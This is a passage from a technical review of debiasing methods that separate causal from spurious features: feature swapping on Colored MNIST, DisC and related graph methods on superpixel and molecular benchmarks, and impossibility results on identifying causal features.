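In all three benchmarks, every value of the bias feature is correlated with a label. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Debiasing* that real datasets are seldom like this. They measured how far each value of the bias feature shifts the distribution of labels, then calculated the share of samples whose value shifts it by more than a threshold. At a low threshold, this share was 100% in the usual benchmarks, but 8% in COCO, a large photograph collection in which skateboards tend to appear with men, and 15% in COMPAS, a set of risk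 scores for convicted offenders.

They built versions of Colored MNIST to match and measured average accuracy on a balanced test set:

| Bias in the training data | Standard | Learning from Failure | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, in nearly all images | 53.4% | 64.6% | 67.4% |
| Strong, in few images | 89.8% | 63.3% | 72.2% |
| Weak, in few images | 91.7% | 69.7% | 74.9% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 75.2% |

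Swapping helped only in the first case. With unbiased training data, it cost 19 points.

Kuang and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the difficulty weight. When most images carry no useful colour cue, the bias branch has to learn shapes to classify them. Its loss on these images is then low, so they get a low weight, and the causal branch learns little from the images that best show what a digit looks like. Performance fell less with swapping than with Learning from Failure, which uses the same weights without swapping.

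The remedy is to cut each image into patches and shuffle them before the bias branch trains on it. Shuffling destroys the shape but keeps the colour. With this change, the swapping method reached 92.2% on the unbiased data. The remedy requires knowing what kind of feature defines the task, but not what the bias is.

### A contrastive loss over swapped features

*Partition-and-Debias* (Li, Vo and Nakayama, 2023) adds a loss that compares predictions with each other to the swap loss, which compares each prediction with a label. The method is meant for images with several biases at once. It attaches a causal classifier and a bias classifier at each of four depths in the network, and a small gating module sets how much each depth contributes to the final prediction.

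After an initial period with a two-branch loss like that of Lee and colleagues, the model makes two kinds of joined vectors for each sample. A positive vector keeps the sample's causal vector and takes another sample's bias vector. Negative vectors keep the sample's bias vector and take the causal vectors of other samples. At each depth, the added loss is

L_con = −log [ exp(−d(ŷ, ŷ⁺)) / Σ exp(−d(ŷ, y′)) ],

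where ŷ is the prediction for the original sample, ŷ⁺ the prediction for the positive vector, and d the distance between two predictions. The sum runs over the positive and all the negatives. The loss is small when changing the bias vector leaves the prediction almost unchanged and changing the causal vector moves it a long way.

The negatives come from randomly chosen samples, which may belong to the same class as the original. In a balanced task with two classes, about half of them do, and for these the loss pushes apart predictions that should agree.

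The gain from this loss was small. On a version of Biased MNIST with seven biases, removing it lowered accuracy from 70.43% to 69.88%, well within the variation between runs. On chest X-rays from two sources, where the source is correlated with the diagnosis, removing it lowered accuracy from 60.73% to 58.10%. Adding the gating module to the basic two-branch loss helped far more on Biased MNIST, raising accuracy from 44.11% to 68.90%.

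Li, Vo and Nakayama also tested the original swapping method. At the 95% bias level, it did worse than a plain network on Biased MNIST (44.52% against 53.86%), on the X-rays (50.93% against 56.83%) and on faces sorted by age (64.19% against 74.31%). It did better on BAR, the set of photographs of actions (58.97% against 51.85%). The plain network had already been trained on a large photograph collection, which makes it a stronger baseline than the standard networks in Lee and colleagues' tests.

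Other methods produce examples that conflict with the bias without recombining separated feature vectors. *BiaSwap* (2021) transfers the bias between whole images. *SelecMix* (2022) blends pairs of training samples that contradict the bias, without disentanglement or an image generator. In its experiments, it consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially when bias-conflicting samples were scarce.

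### Is a swapped vector a counterfactual?

Papers often call swapped vectors counterfactual, but the word has a stricter meaning in the theory of causation. A counterfactual concerns one particular case, such as what this image of a red zero would have looked like if the zero had been blue. Answering that question requires inferring the circumstances that produced the image, then changing the colour, and then using a causal model to work out the effects of that change. Swapping uses no causal model. It replaces one vector and holds the other fixed, and there may be no image that an encoder would map to the resulting combination.

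The difference hardly matters for Colored MNIST, because a program painted the strokes and the colour affects nothing else in the image. If z_b held only colour and z_c only shape, the swapped vector would match the vector of the same zero painted blue. Faces are more complicated, because gender affects some of the signs people use to judge age.

Li, Sun and Feng (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning via Counterfactual Intervention*, use a causal graph of faces in which age and gender both influence baldness and beards. Their model first encodes an image as independent factors ε, and then links them through

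z = Aᵀz + ε,

where the matrix A records how strongly each attribute affects the others. If someone changes the gender in this model, the beard and the baldness change too, while changing the beard leaves gender alone. Swapping has no such mechanism. If the causal vector of an old man records baldness as a sign of age, it still records baldness after it is joined to a woman's bias vector.

The "counterfactual intervention" in the paper's title is the method for estimating A. Li, Sun and Feng extend the usual graph with other influences on the attributes, such as the image itself and a person's genes and habits. To find the effect of age on baldness, they train a classifier to predict baldness from the image and the other annotations. They compare its output when it receives the person's true age label with its output when that label is set to zero:

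effect = Y(age, Ω) − Y(0, Ω),

where Y is the classifier's score and Ω stands for the other inputs. Influences that add the same amount to both scores cancel out. They also reweight the classes, because bald people are rare in the data.

The model needs a correct graph and labels for every attribute in it, so it cannot replace swapping where nobody has labelled the bias. With labels for only 10% of the images, it reproduced 75% of the graph's causal links on the faces used to study age, down from 100%.

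Swapping is better described as approximating a distribution than as producing a counterfactual for each image. It approximates the distribution that would arise if somebody had assigned colours to digits at random, which in causal terms is the result of an intervention. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) similarly describes a way to generate images with a chosen attribute while other characteristics keep their usual distribution in the population, and it states that the resulting samples are not counterfactuals for individual cases. Approximating the distribution is enough for training a classifier, because training requires examples where the bias and the label are unrelated rather than an accurate alternative version of each image.

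*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) describes a related method as an intervention. The method uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same vector space, and combines an object's vector with the vectors of other contexts. These contexts can come from other images in the batch, a collection of scenes or written descriptions. The classifier then predicts from the combined vectors.

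### What happens when the parts are poorly separated?

Even the weaker claim requires z_b to contain all of the bias information. Suppose the causal vector of a red zero records colour as well as shape. After a swap, the joined vector has red in z_c, blue in z_b and the label "zero". Across the batch, the red in z_c still accompanies zeros about 99% of the time, because it moves with the causal vector. The swap therefore teaches the causal classifier to ignore the colour in z_b but not the copy in z_c. It may even increase reliance on that copy, since the colour in z_b no longer helps predict the label. Only the difficulty weight discourages the classifier from using the copy.

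Shape information in z_b causes a different problem, because the joined vector then contains traces of two digits but has only one label in the causal branch. The causal classifier can learn to ignore the traces of the seven if z_c describes the zero well, but otherwise "zero" is effectively a wrong label for that vector. This problem is most likely early in training, when both encoders still output a mixture of shape and colour, which is a reason to delay the swap.

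Research on large pretrained image models suggests that copies of a bias feature are common. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compares two ways to stop a classifier from using a spurious concept: removing the concept's direction from the model's representation, and training the classifier on counterfactual examples in which the concept changes. On the paper's scale of improvement, removal scored 53.4 and counterfactual training 84.7 on the Square dataset. For recognising blond hair in celebrity portraits, removal scored 22.6 and counterfactual training 70.6. According to the paper, the model spreads a concept over several redundant directions, so removing one leaves the others.

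Poor separation also reduced the benefit of the counterfactuals. In a version of the method that requires fewer checks, a person judges each direction once, as spurious or not, instead of having every counterfactual checked separately. This did not reduce the improvement on Square. On the portraits, where the directions were less cleanly separated, about a third of the improvement was lost, because each judgement accepted or rejected all the examples from a direction together.

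## How does the method work on graphs?

A graph consists of points, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. A graph neural network starts with a vector of features for each node. In each layer, it updates every node's vector by combining it with those of the neighbouring nodes. After the last layer, it combines all the node vectors into one representation of the graph, for instance by averaging them. A classifier then uses this representation to predict a label.

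The main test case of Fan and colleagues, CMNIST-75sp, turns handwritten digits into graphs. Each image gets a coloured background and is divided into at most 75 small patches, called superpixels. Each patch becomes a node with two features for its position and three for its average colour. Edges join nearby patches. The digit's nodes and edges form the causal subgraph, because they determine the label, and the coloured background forms the bias subgraph. At a bias degree of 0.9, 90% of the training graphs for each digit have that digit's usual background colour, and the other 10% have a random one.

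### How DisC splits a graph

Fan and colleagues call their method DisC. It adapts the two-branch model with feature swapping and adds a mask that divides the edges between the branches:

1. A small network with two layers reads the features x_i and x_j of the two nodes that an edge joins, and gives the edge a score, α_ij = MLP([x_i, x_j]).
2. A sigmoid function turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, c_ij = 1/(1 + e^(−α_ij)), which is the probability that the edge belongs to the causal subgraph. The edge's weight in the bias subgraph is b_ij = 1 − c_ij.
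3. Two graph networks of the same design encode the two subgraphs. One uses the weights c_ij and produces z_c, and the other uses b_ij and produces z_b.
4. Both classifiers receive the two vectors joined together, and the branches train with the same pair of losses as in the image method.
5. From epoch 100 of 200, where an epoch is one pass through the training data, the model also swaps bias vectors between the graphs in each batch.

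An edge with a score of 2, for example, gets a weight of 0.88 in the causal subgraph and 0.12 in the bias subgraph. An edge with a score of 0 gets a weight of 0.5 in each.

The same small network scores every edge in every graph, so it can learn what causal edges have in common across the dataset and can mask new graphs without retraining. Fan and colleagues describe this as a global view. However, each edge's score depends only on the features of its two end nodes. This may be enough for superpixels, where colour helps tell strokes from background. In a molecule, two bonds whose end atoms had the same features would get the same score, even if only one of the bonds belonged to the group of atoms that determines the label.

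DisC also relies more on swapping than the image method did. It weights the loss on swapped vectors ten times as heavily as the loss on the originals, whereas Lee and colleagues weighted the two equally for Colored MNIST. If we ignore the difficulty weights and count the causal branch's training examples by their weight in the loss, about 83% conflict with the bias, close to the 90% at which colour would stop being informative.

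### Node features reach both branches

The mask changes only the edges. In symbols, the two subgraphs are

G_c = (M_c ⊙ A, X) and G_b = (M_b ⊙ A, X),

where A records which nodes are linked, M_c and M_b hold the edge weights, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and X holds the node features. Both subgraphs contain the same X, including the colour of every patch.

Giving an edge a weight of zero stops its two nodes from exchanging information but leaves both nodes in the graph. A background patch with no edges still has its colour, which enters the representation when the network pools the node vectors. So even a mask that picks out the digit perfectly doesn't keep colour out of z_c. The mask makes the digit's shape easier for the causal branch to learn, but only the losses and the swapping discourage the branch from using colour.

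### Accuracy on the superpixel graphs

Fan and colleagues built two more datasets in the same way, CFashion-75sp from pictures of clothing and CKuzushiji-75sp from handwritten Japanese characters. Each has ten classes and 10,000 training graphs. The researchers added DisC to the graph networks GCN, GIN and GCNII. The table gives each network's accuracy on unbiased test graphs, averaged over four runs, first without DisC and then with it.

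| Dataset | Bias degree | GCN | GIN | GCNII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST-75sp | 0.8 | 50.43% → 82.60% | 57.75% → 82.10% | 69.70% → 79.50% |
| CMNIST-75sp | 0.9 | 28.97% → 78.14% | 36.78% → 74.90% | 57.68% → 76.00% |
| CMNIST-75sp | 0.95 | 13.50% → 63.47% | 16.04% → 58.58% | 41.00% → 60.54% |
| CFashion-75sp | 0.8 | 63.60% → 66.85% | 64.25% → 67.10% | 66.68% → 66.47% |
| CFashion-75sp | 0.9 | 57.22% → 65.33% | 58.03% → 59.90% | 60.58% → 65.48% |
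| CFashion-75sp | 0.95 | 47.69% → 63.93% | 49.74% → 55.80% | 53.18% → 61.75% |
| CKuzushiji-75sp | 0.8 | 38.45% → 55.53% | 41.83% → 55.18% | 48.53% → 54.90% |
| CKuzushiji-75sp | 0.9 | 28.35% → 48.13% | 30.09% → 41.75% | 36.23% → 44.73% |
| CKuzushiji-75sp | 0.95 | 20.70% → 36.63% | 21.18% → 30.25% | 25.60% → 36.95% |

DisC did better than the plain network in 26 of the 27 comparisons. The exception was GCNII on CFashion-75sp at a bias degree of 0.8, where the two scored almost the same. The gains were largest where the plain network relied most on colour. At a bias degree of 0.95 on CMNIST-75sp, the plain GCN scored little more than the 10% expected from guessing.

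The paper's headline average improvements of 4.47% to 169.17% are relative gains rather than percentage points. For example, a rise from 13.50% to 63.47% is 50 points, but a relative gain of 370%. The 169.17% figure is for CMNIST-75sp at the two higher bias degrees, where the average gain was about 36 points. The 4.47% figure is for CFashion-75sp at a bias degree of 0.8, where the average gain was about 2 points.

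Fan and colleagues also tested the networks on backgrounds in ten other colours. On CMNIST-75sp, the plain GCN's accuracy dropped to 36.88%, 23.07% and 11.88% at the three bias degrees, while DisC on the same network scored 82.73%, 77.70% and 65.48%, about the same as with familiar colours. However, one of the ten colours, a pure cyan, was the training colour for the digit 5, and another was almost the same orange as the training colour for the digit 6. The test still shows that DisC depends less on colour than the plain networks do, but it is a weaker test of unfamiliar colours than its description implies.

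### Is it the mask or the swapping?

Fan and colleagues tested what the mask adds by running Lee and colleagues' image method with graph networks as encoders. With GCN on CMNIST-75sp, this version scored 64.95%, 56.65% and 46.83% at the three bias degrees, between the scores of the plain network and DisC. It was less reliable elsewhere. With GCNII on CFashion-75sp at a bias degree of 0.8, it scored 50.63%, 16 points below the plain network.

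Fan and colleagues then removed swapping from both methods. Without it, DisC was still more accurate than the adapted image method in most cases, so the mask helps by itself. Restoring the swaps raised DisC's accuracy further, but seldom helped the image method and sometimes made it worse. They conclude that swapping helps only when the vectors are well separated, and that swapped vectors otherwise act as noise.

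This explanation is plausible, but the comparison was not quite fair to the image method because it used DisC's settings, including the weight of ten on the swap loss. If the swapped vectors were noisy, that weight would have made the noise much more harmful than under the original settings.

A later method gives more evidence that swapping helps when there is a mask. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs via Progressive Inference*, propose GPro, which removes the lowest-scoring edges from the causal subgraph in several steps instead of scoring all the edges once. It keeps the two branches and makes two kinds of counterfactual vector, one by the usual swap and the other by giving a graph's bias vector the mean and variance of another graph's. At a bias degree of 0.9, removing the loss on both kinds lowered the score by 4.59 points on CMNIST-75sp,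 6.75 on CFashion-75sp and 10.10 on CKuzushiji-75sp. Removing only one kind lowered it by less than 2 points, so either kind alone gave most of the benefit. The full method scored 87.58% on CMNIST-75sp at 0.9 and 79.34% at 0.95, well above DisC.

The learned masks also capture information about the data that networks outside DisC can use. Fan and colleagues learned a mask with GCN, removed up to 60% of the edges with the lowest causal weights, and trained ordinary GIN and GCNII networks on the remaining weighted graphs. Both networks were more accurate than when trained on the original graphs, although the node colours were still present in the pruned graphs.

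### Two other ways to find the causal subgraph

DIR, the method of *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), intervenes on the graphs to create several artificial versions of the training distribution. It looks for a subgraph that predicts the label equally well in all of them, rather than trying to amplify the bias. A pattern that predicts the label in only some versions is probably spurious.

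In the tests by Fan and colleagues, DIR scored about 10% on CMNIST-75sp at every bias degree. They suggest that its ordinary cross-entropy loss does not capture a strong bias well and that its fixed threshold for dividing graphs is not ideal. The score could mean that DIR relied entirely on colour or that it learned nothing, because both would give 10% accuracy on an unbiased test set with ten classes. DIR did somewhat better on other digit graphs, scoring 20.36% on MNIST-75sp in *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2025), compared with 25.29% for CIGA, another method that looks for causal subgraphs.

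*Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (2021) proposes causal attention learning (CAL), which is closer to DisC. Unlike DisC, CAL masks node features as well as edges, so it can reduce the influence of a background patch's colour in the causal subgraph. It also computes the masks after a graph network has encoded the whole graph, so an edge's score can reflect its surroundings. The final prediction uses only the causal subgraph. *Context-aware Graph Causality Inference for Few-Shot Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes how CAL applies a backdoor adjustment during training, a correction from causal statistics that averages over a confounding factor, here the non-causal parts.

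Xu and colleagues compared CAL with the published DisC results on the three superpixel datasets. With GCN as the base network, DisC was more accurate than CAL in eight of nine cases, scoring 78.14% against 67.89% on CMNIST-75sp at 0.9. But CAL with a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, beat the best version of DisC in eight of nine cases, scoring 81.57% in the same test. There are no results for DisC with that network, so the comparison does not establish which method is better. It does show that the base network can matter as much as the debiasing method.

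### Limits of the original tests

All three datasets are synthetic, and the bias in each is a background colour that the designers chose. Fan and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate during training using a validation set with a bias degree of only 0.5, which someone with only heavily biased data would not have. They reported the accuracy at the last training step rather than the highest accuracy, which limits this advantage.

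Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that DisC has no category for parts of a graph that are neither causal nor biased. Because c_ij and b_ij add up to 1, every edge must have a weight of at least 0.5 in one of the subgraphs, even if it carries no information about the label. The assumption of two parts remains common. For example, *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) assumes that each graph consists of a causal subgraph and a spurious one that do not overlap.

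### Results on real molecules

Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared the three methods on molecules whose scaffold (core structure), size or assay (the lab test that measured their activity) differs between training and testing. The tasks were to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV, how it acts on a drug target (EC50) and whether it crosses the blood-brain barrier (BBBP). The scores are ROC-AUC, the percent chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50. PrunE is Yao and colleagues' own method.

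| Task | What differs | Plain training | DIR | DisC | CAL | PrunE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Scaffold | 69.58 | 68.07 | 68.07 | 67.37 | 71.84 |
| HIV | Size | 59.94 | 58.08 | 58.76 | 57.95 | 64.99 |
| EC50 | Scaffold | 62.77 | 63.91 | 59.10 | 65.03 | 67.56 |
| EC50 | Size | 61.03 | 61.91 | 57.64 | 60.92 | 65.46 |
| EC50 | Assay | 64.93 | 66.13 | 61.94 | 74.93 | 78.01 |
| BBBP | Scaffold | 68.10 | 66.86 | 67.12 | 68.06 | 70.32 |
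| BBBP | Size | 78.29 | 76.40 | 56.59 | 79.50 | 81.59 |

DisC scored below plain training on all seven tests, although on five of them the gap was within the variation between runs. DIR and CAL each beat plain training on three. The only large gain among these three older methods was CAL's 10 points on the EC50 assay test.

DisC did worse in an earlier comparison, in *Learning Invariant Molecular Representation in Latent Discrete Space* (2023), scoring below plain training in nine of ten tests. On HIV with new scaffolds, it scored 58.85 against plain training's 69.55. It scored higher, 74.11 against 61.91, only in a test where the strength of the correlation between a molecule's size and its label changed, which is the kind of problem DisC addresses. In the same kind of test with scaffolds instead of size, it scored 64.82 against 72.48.

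*Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (Shen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) also lists the three methods, but nearly all its molecular figures for them repeat the 2023 ones and add no independent evidence. It also gives results for a different set of coloured digit graphs, in which the digits' colours change between training and testing. DisC scored 23.53% on this set, DIR 22.53% and CAL 27.15%, compared with 26.64% for plain training. Even on digit graphs, then, DisC's advantage depends on how the data are biased.

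DIR has also done badly at predicting quantities. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) reports that DIR's error on the molecules of GOOD-ZINC was 1.8 to 3.7 times that of plain training. Not every method that selects subgraphs has this problem, since GSAT, another such method, had a lower error than plain training in all eight tests.

### Why molecules are harder

One likely reason is that many of these tests lack the kind of bias that DisC needs. Scaffolds change between training and test, but they may not have been an easy way to predict the label in training. If they weren't, the difficulty weight can mislead the causal branch, as it did in the image method on unbiased digits.

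The causal part of a molecule is also harder to isolate. Shen and colleagues note that its boundary is often unclear, and that the causal parts of molecules in different classes may differ by a single atom or bond. A small error in the mask can therefore remove the information that decides the label. Some methods add or replace groups of atoms to imitate new conditions. *Peeling Context from Cause for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) warns that the resulting molecules may be chemically unrealistic and may widen the gap between training and test data. Swapping vectors avoids building such molecules, but the joined vectors may not correspond to any real molecule either.

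### Later methods

Yao and colleagues examined how often masks miss causal edges. They used Motif, a synthetic dataset in which a small pattern attached to a larger graph determines the label, and tested three methods that try to pick out the causal edges directly. All three tended to give some causal edges a low probability and some spurious edges a high one. PrunE instead tries to remove the edges that contribute least. Its loss is

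L = CE + λ₁ (s − η)² + λ₂ · mean |p_ij − ε|,

where s is the share of edges that the model keeps, η is a target for that share (usually between 0.5 and 0.85), and p_ij is the probability of keeping an edge. The last term covers only the lowest-scoring edges and pushes their probabilities towards ε, a number close to zero. Ordinary cross-entropy protects the edges that help predict the label.

PrunE has no bias branch and does no swapping, yet it scored 91.48% on Motif with new base graphs, compared with 68.66% for plain training and 51.08% for DisC. Its weakness is that it keeps some spurious edges that are strongly linked to the label, because they also help prediction. These are the edges that matter most in heavily biased data such as CMNIST-75sp, on which Yao and colleagues did not report results. On HIV, PrunE scored 79.50 when the correlation with molecule size changed, compared with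 63.26 for plain training.

Other methods do not divide the edges. iMoLD, a 2023 method for molecules, encodes the whole graph and then separates causal from spurious information within the node vectors. In its own tests, it ranked first on 16 of 18 molecular datasets. LIRS, which *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses for comparison, learns the spurious features first and then removes them from the features of a plainly trained network. On Motif, it scored well below PrunE with new base graphs (75.51%) but above it when the graphs differed in size. Yao and colleagues attribute the latter result to the larger and more complex spurious parts of those graphs, which PrunE struggles to remove completely.

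## When can causal and spurious features be told apart at all?

A method that splits a representation into causal and bias parts has to decide which part is causal, and the training data may not contain enough information to do so. Suppose a dataset has two labels, each with a usual shape and a usual colour. Shape and colour each match the label in 95% of images, and shape mismatches occur independently of colour mismatches.

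| Shape | Colour | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | Matches the label | 90.25% |
| Matches the label | Conflicts | 4.75% |
| Conflicts | Matches the label | 4.75% |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 0.25% |

The table stays the same if we swap the words "shape" and "colour", so it fits two situations. In one, people label the images by shape and make mistakes 5% of the time, while colour is only correlated with the label. In the other, they label by colour. A procedure that uses only the data must give the same answer in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them. More data would only give more precise estimates of the four shares. If shape is the causal feature but the procedure picks colour, a classifier that uses only colour drops from 95% accuracy to 50% once colour and label are unrelated.

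Causal features are identifiable if the data distribution and some stated assumptions allow only one answer about which features are causal. The two-branch method tells them apart by assuming that the network learns the bias first. Lee and colleagues' Colored MNIST offers another clue, because shape always matches the label while colour has exceptions. But a rule that picks the feature that always matches the label works only if every label is correct.

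### What if the task is to name the colour?

Suppose we keep the images of Colored MNIST but change the task to naming the colour, so that the digit's shape becomes the bias feature. Colour is still the easier feature, so the bias branch would learn it first, and generalised cross-entropy would strengthen that preference. The branch would then correctly label both a red zero and a red seven as red. As Nam and colleagues observed, aligned and conflicting images would have about the same loss, so the difficulty weight could not distinguish them.

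The causal branch would then train on roughly the original mix of images and learn colour too. After a swap, the label for this branch still comes from the image that supplied z_c, so its classifier would learn to use the colour in z_c and ignore the colour in z_b. Accuracy could stay high, because a standard network is already almost perfect on this task. But the "bias" vector would contain colour, the causal feature, and anyone who relied on the vector's name would wrongly conclude that colour was spurious.

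Labelling errors make the outcome worse. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, tested this on two binary classification datasets. In CMNIST, a noisy version of Colored MNIST, the digit's shape is causal and matches the label in 75% of the training images, while colour matches in 85%. In MCOLOR the percentages are the same, but colour is the causal feature. In the test images, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

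| Method | Test accuracy, shape causal (CMNIST) | Test accuracy, colour causal (MCOLOR) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the causal feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from Failure did worse than standard training when colour was causal, probably because a network relying on colour fails on the 15% of images whose colour conflicts with the label. Shape matches the label in three quarters of those images, so giving them more weight rewards the use of shape.

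EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) uses the errors of a biased model to divide the data into groups, then searches for features that predict the label equally well in each group. It selected shape on both datasets, which was right for CMNIST and badly wrong for MCOLOR. Only IRM (invariant risk minimisation) did well on both. It searches for the same kind of stable feature, but is given labels showing which of two sources, or environments, each training image came from.

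### The impossibility theorem for data without labels

The best-known result of this kind concerns the older and more ambitious form of disentanglement, which seeks a separate coordinate for every factor. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that a learner that sees only unlabeled inputs cannot achieve this without assumptions about both the models and the data.

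The theorem starts from at least two independent hidden factors, z = (z₁, …, z_d), with density p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d). There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor. Formally, ∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j.

The proof builds such a function in four steps:

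1. Replace each factor's value by the probability of a value no larger than it. This gives independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each of these numbers into a standard normal variable.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries. This mixes all the coordinates, but independent standard normal variables keep their joint distribution under any such matrix.
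4. Reverse the second step and then the first, to return to the original scale.

For example, suppose an object's size s and hue h are independent standard normal variables. Then a = (s + h)/√2 and b = (s − h)/√2 are too. One program could draw s and h at random and render the object. A second could draw a and b, then compute s = (a + b)/√2 and h = (a − b)/√2 before rendering it the same way. Both programs produce the same distribution of images. A representation with separate coordinates for size and hue is disentangled with respect to the first program but entangled with respect to the second, because changing a alone changes both size and hue.

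*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that even infinite data would not help. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had obtained a similar result in 1999 for recovering independent signals from a nonlinear mixture. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features. Those features may be interpretable without being the only possible set.

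The theorem applies to arbitrary generative models with independent factors. Real data may have further structure that a suitable method could exploit, so disentanglement can still succeed in practice. However, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets and found no reliable way to recognise a good model without labels. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Settings that had worked well on another dataset beat a random choice of model just 59.3% of the time.

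### Correlated factors make the problem worse

When factors are independent, entangled and disentangled models fit the data equally well. Träuble and colleagues proved that when factors are correlated, an entangled model can fit better. For example, if size and viewing angle are correlated, a model that gives them separate, independent coordinates would generate combinations that rarely or never occur in the data.

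An entanglement score measures how hard two factors are to separate in the representation. For size and angle, the average score was 0.08 with no correlation and rose to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation grew stronger. The typical score for uncorrelated pairs stayed at about 0.09.

The models mixed the factors but retained information about them. One model could even reconstruct objects with combinations of size and angle absent from its training data. With the strongest correlation, a linear correction based on labels for only 100 images reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. The correction failed in some cases, such as with categories that have no natural order. It also requires labels for both correlated factors, including the bias in a debiasing problem.

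Even complete labels don't guarantee that a model will separate causal from spurious features if the training objective rewards mixing them. In Funke and colleagues' linear example, the model trained only to minimise prediction error estimated each quantity as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other's.

### What do class labels add?

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues does not directly cover the two-branch method, which trains on class labels. Class labels help separate features that predict the label from features that don't. For example, if size predicts the label and hue does not, ordinary training can learn to use size and ignore hue. But in biased data, causal and spurious features both predict the label.

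Lin and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem for data pooled from several environments with no record of which environment each example came from. Whenever the spurious features are related to the label in the pooled data, another possible process produces exactly the same data but has different causal features, including some that were spurious in the original process. CMNIST and MCOLOR are such a pair. The table shows how often each feature matches the label.

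| Dataset | Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | Shape (causal) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| CMNIST | Colour (spurious) | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| MCOLOR | Shape (spurious) | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| MCOLOR | Colour (causal) | 85% | 85% | 85% |

CMNIST and MCOLOR have identical pooled columns, but anyone who knows the environments can see that shape is the stable feature in CMNIST and colour is the stable feature in MCOLOR. This is why IRM succeeded on both.

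Lin and colleagues then ask when some additional variable Z, such as the time or place of a photograph, can stand in for known environments. Their method uses Z to divide the data into groups. Under some further assumptions, they prove that it finds the causal features if two conditions hold, and that it can fail if either does not:

- Once the causal features are known, no grouping based on Z gives further information about the label.
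- For every spurious feature, some grouping based on Z changes how that feature relates to the label.

A grouping chosen freely using the training images and their labels violates the condition on causal features. If most images with one label go into the same group, two images with the same shape have different chances of carrying that label depending on their group, so even a causal shape looks unstable. EIIL has this problem because it can individually assign each training example to a group.

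Known environments are not enough either if they are too similar. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, use a number γ to measure how much the average values of spurious features differ between environments when the causal features are the same. If γ = 0, the causal features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. In one linear model, the number of samples needed from each environment is proportional to

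k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where d is the number of dimensions, k the number of causal ones and |E| the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, while doubling γ cuts it to a quarter. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones, as long as the differences between them affect every spurious direction.

Zhou and colleagues also construct problems where the data do determine the answer but finding it may take too long. An exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate number of samples, but its running time grows exponentially. Any fast algorithm would also solve a search problem they assume is hard. This is a worst-case result and depends on that assumption, so it doesn't show that ordinary image datasets are this difficult.

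Some recent methods instead state their assumptions openly. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) relies on a "strong spurious assumption" that a model becomes biased only when the spurious features are stronger than the causal ones. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) assumes that the feature a network learns in training is spurious, but acknowledges that it may be causal or a mixture of both. It recommends testing this in a separate environment first, and keeping the ordinary model unless the test finds evidence against that model.

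### The same problem on graphs

In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) proved a corresponding result for graphs made of one causal and one spurious piece. Suppose the causal piece matches the label 80% of the time in two environments, while the spurious piece matches it 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. If the two environments are pooled in equal parts, both pieces match the label 80% of the time, and swapping them changes nothing.

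They also worked out what happens when a method confuses the causal and spurious pieces and then recombines them. In their example, the causal piece matches the label in 75% of the original graphs and the spurious piece in 85%. The method keeps each spurious piece with its label and attaches a randomly chosen causal piece. In the new graphs, the spurious piece still matches the label 85% of the time, but the causal piece matches only 50%, no better than chance. Feature swapping would have the same effect if the two branches had exchanged roles.

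Chen and colleagues propose two minimal assumptions. Variation sufficiency requires that every spurious piece relates differently to the label in at least two training environments, while the causal piece relates to it in the same way. Variation consistency requires that one kind of piece is more strongly related to the label than the other in every environment.

Variation consistency is not enough on its own to remove the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, though Chen and colleagues say it removes that one too. The counterexample uses two datasets, CMNIST and MCOLOR. Colour is the stronger predictor in both environments of each dataset, so both datasets satisfy the two assumptions. Their pooled data are identical, so a learner still needs some reason to treat the stronger feature as causal in one dataset and spurious in the other.

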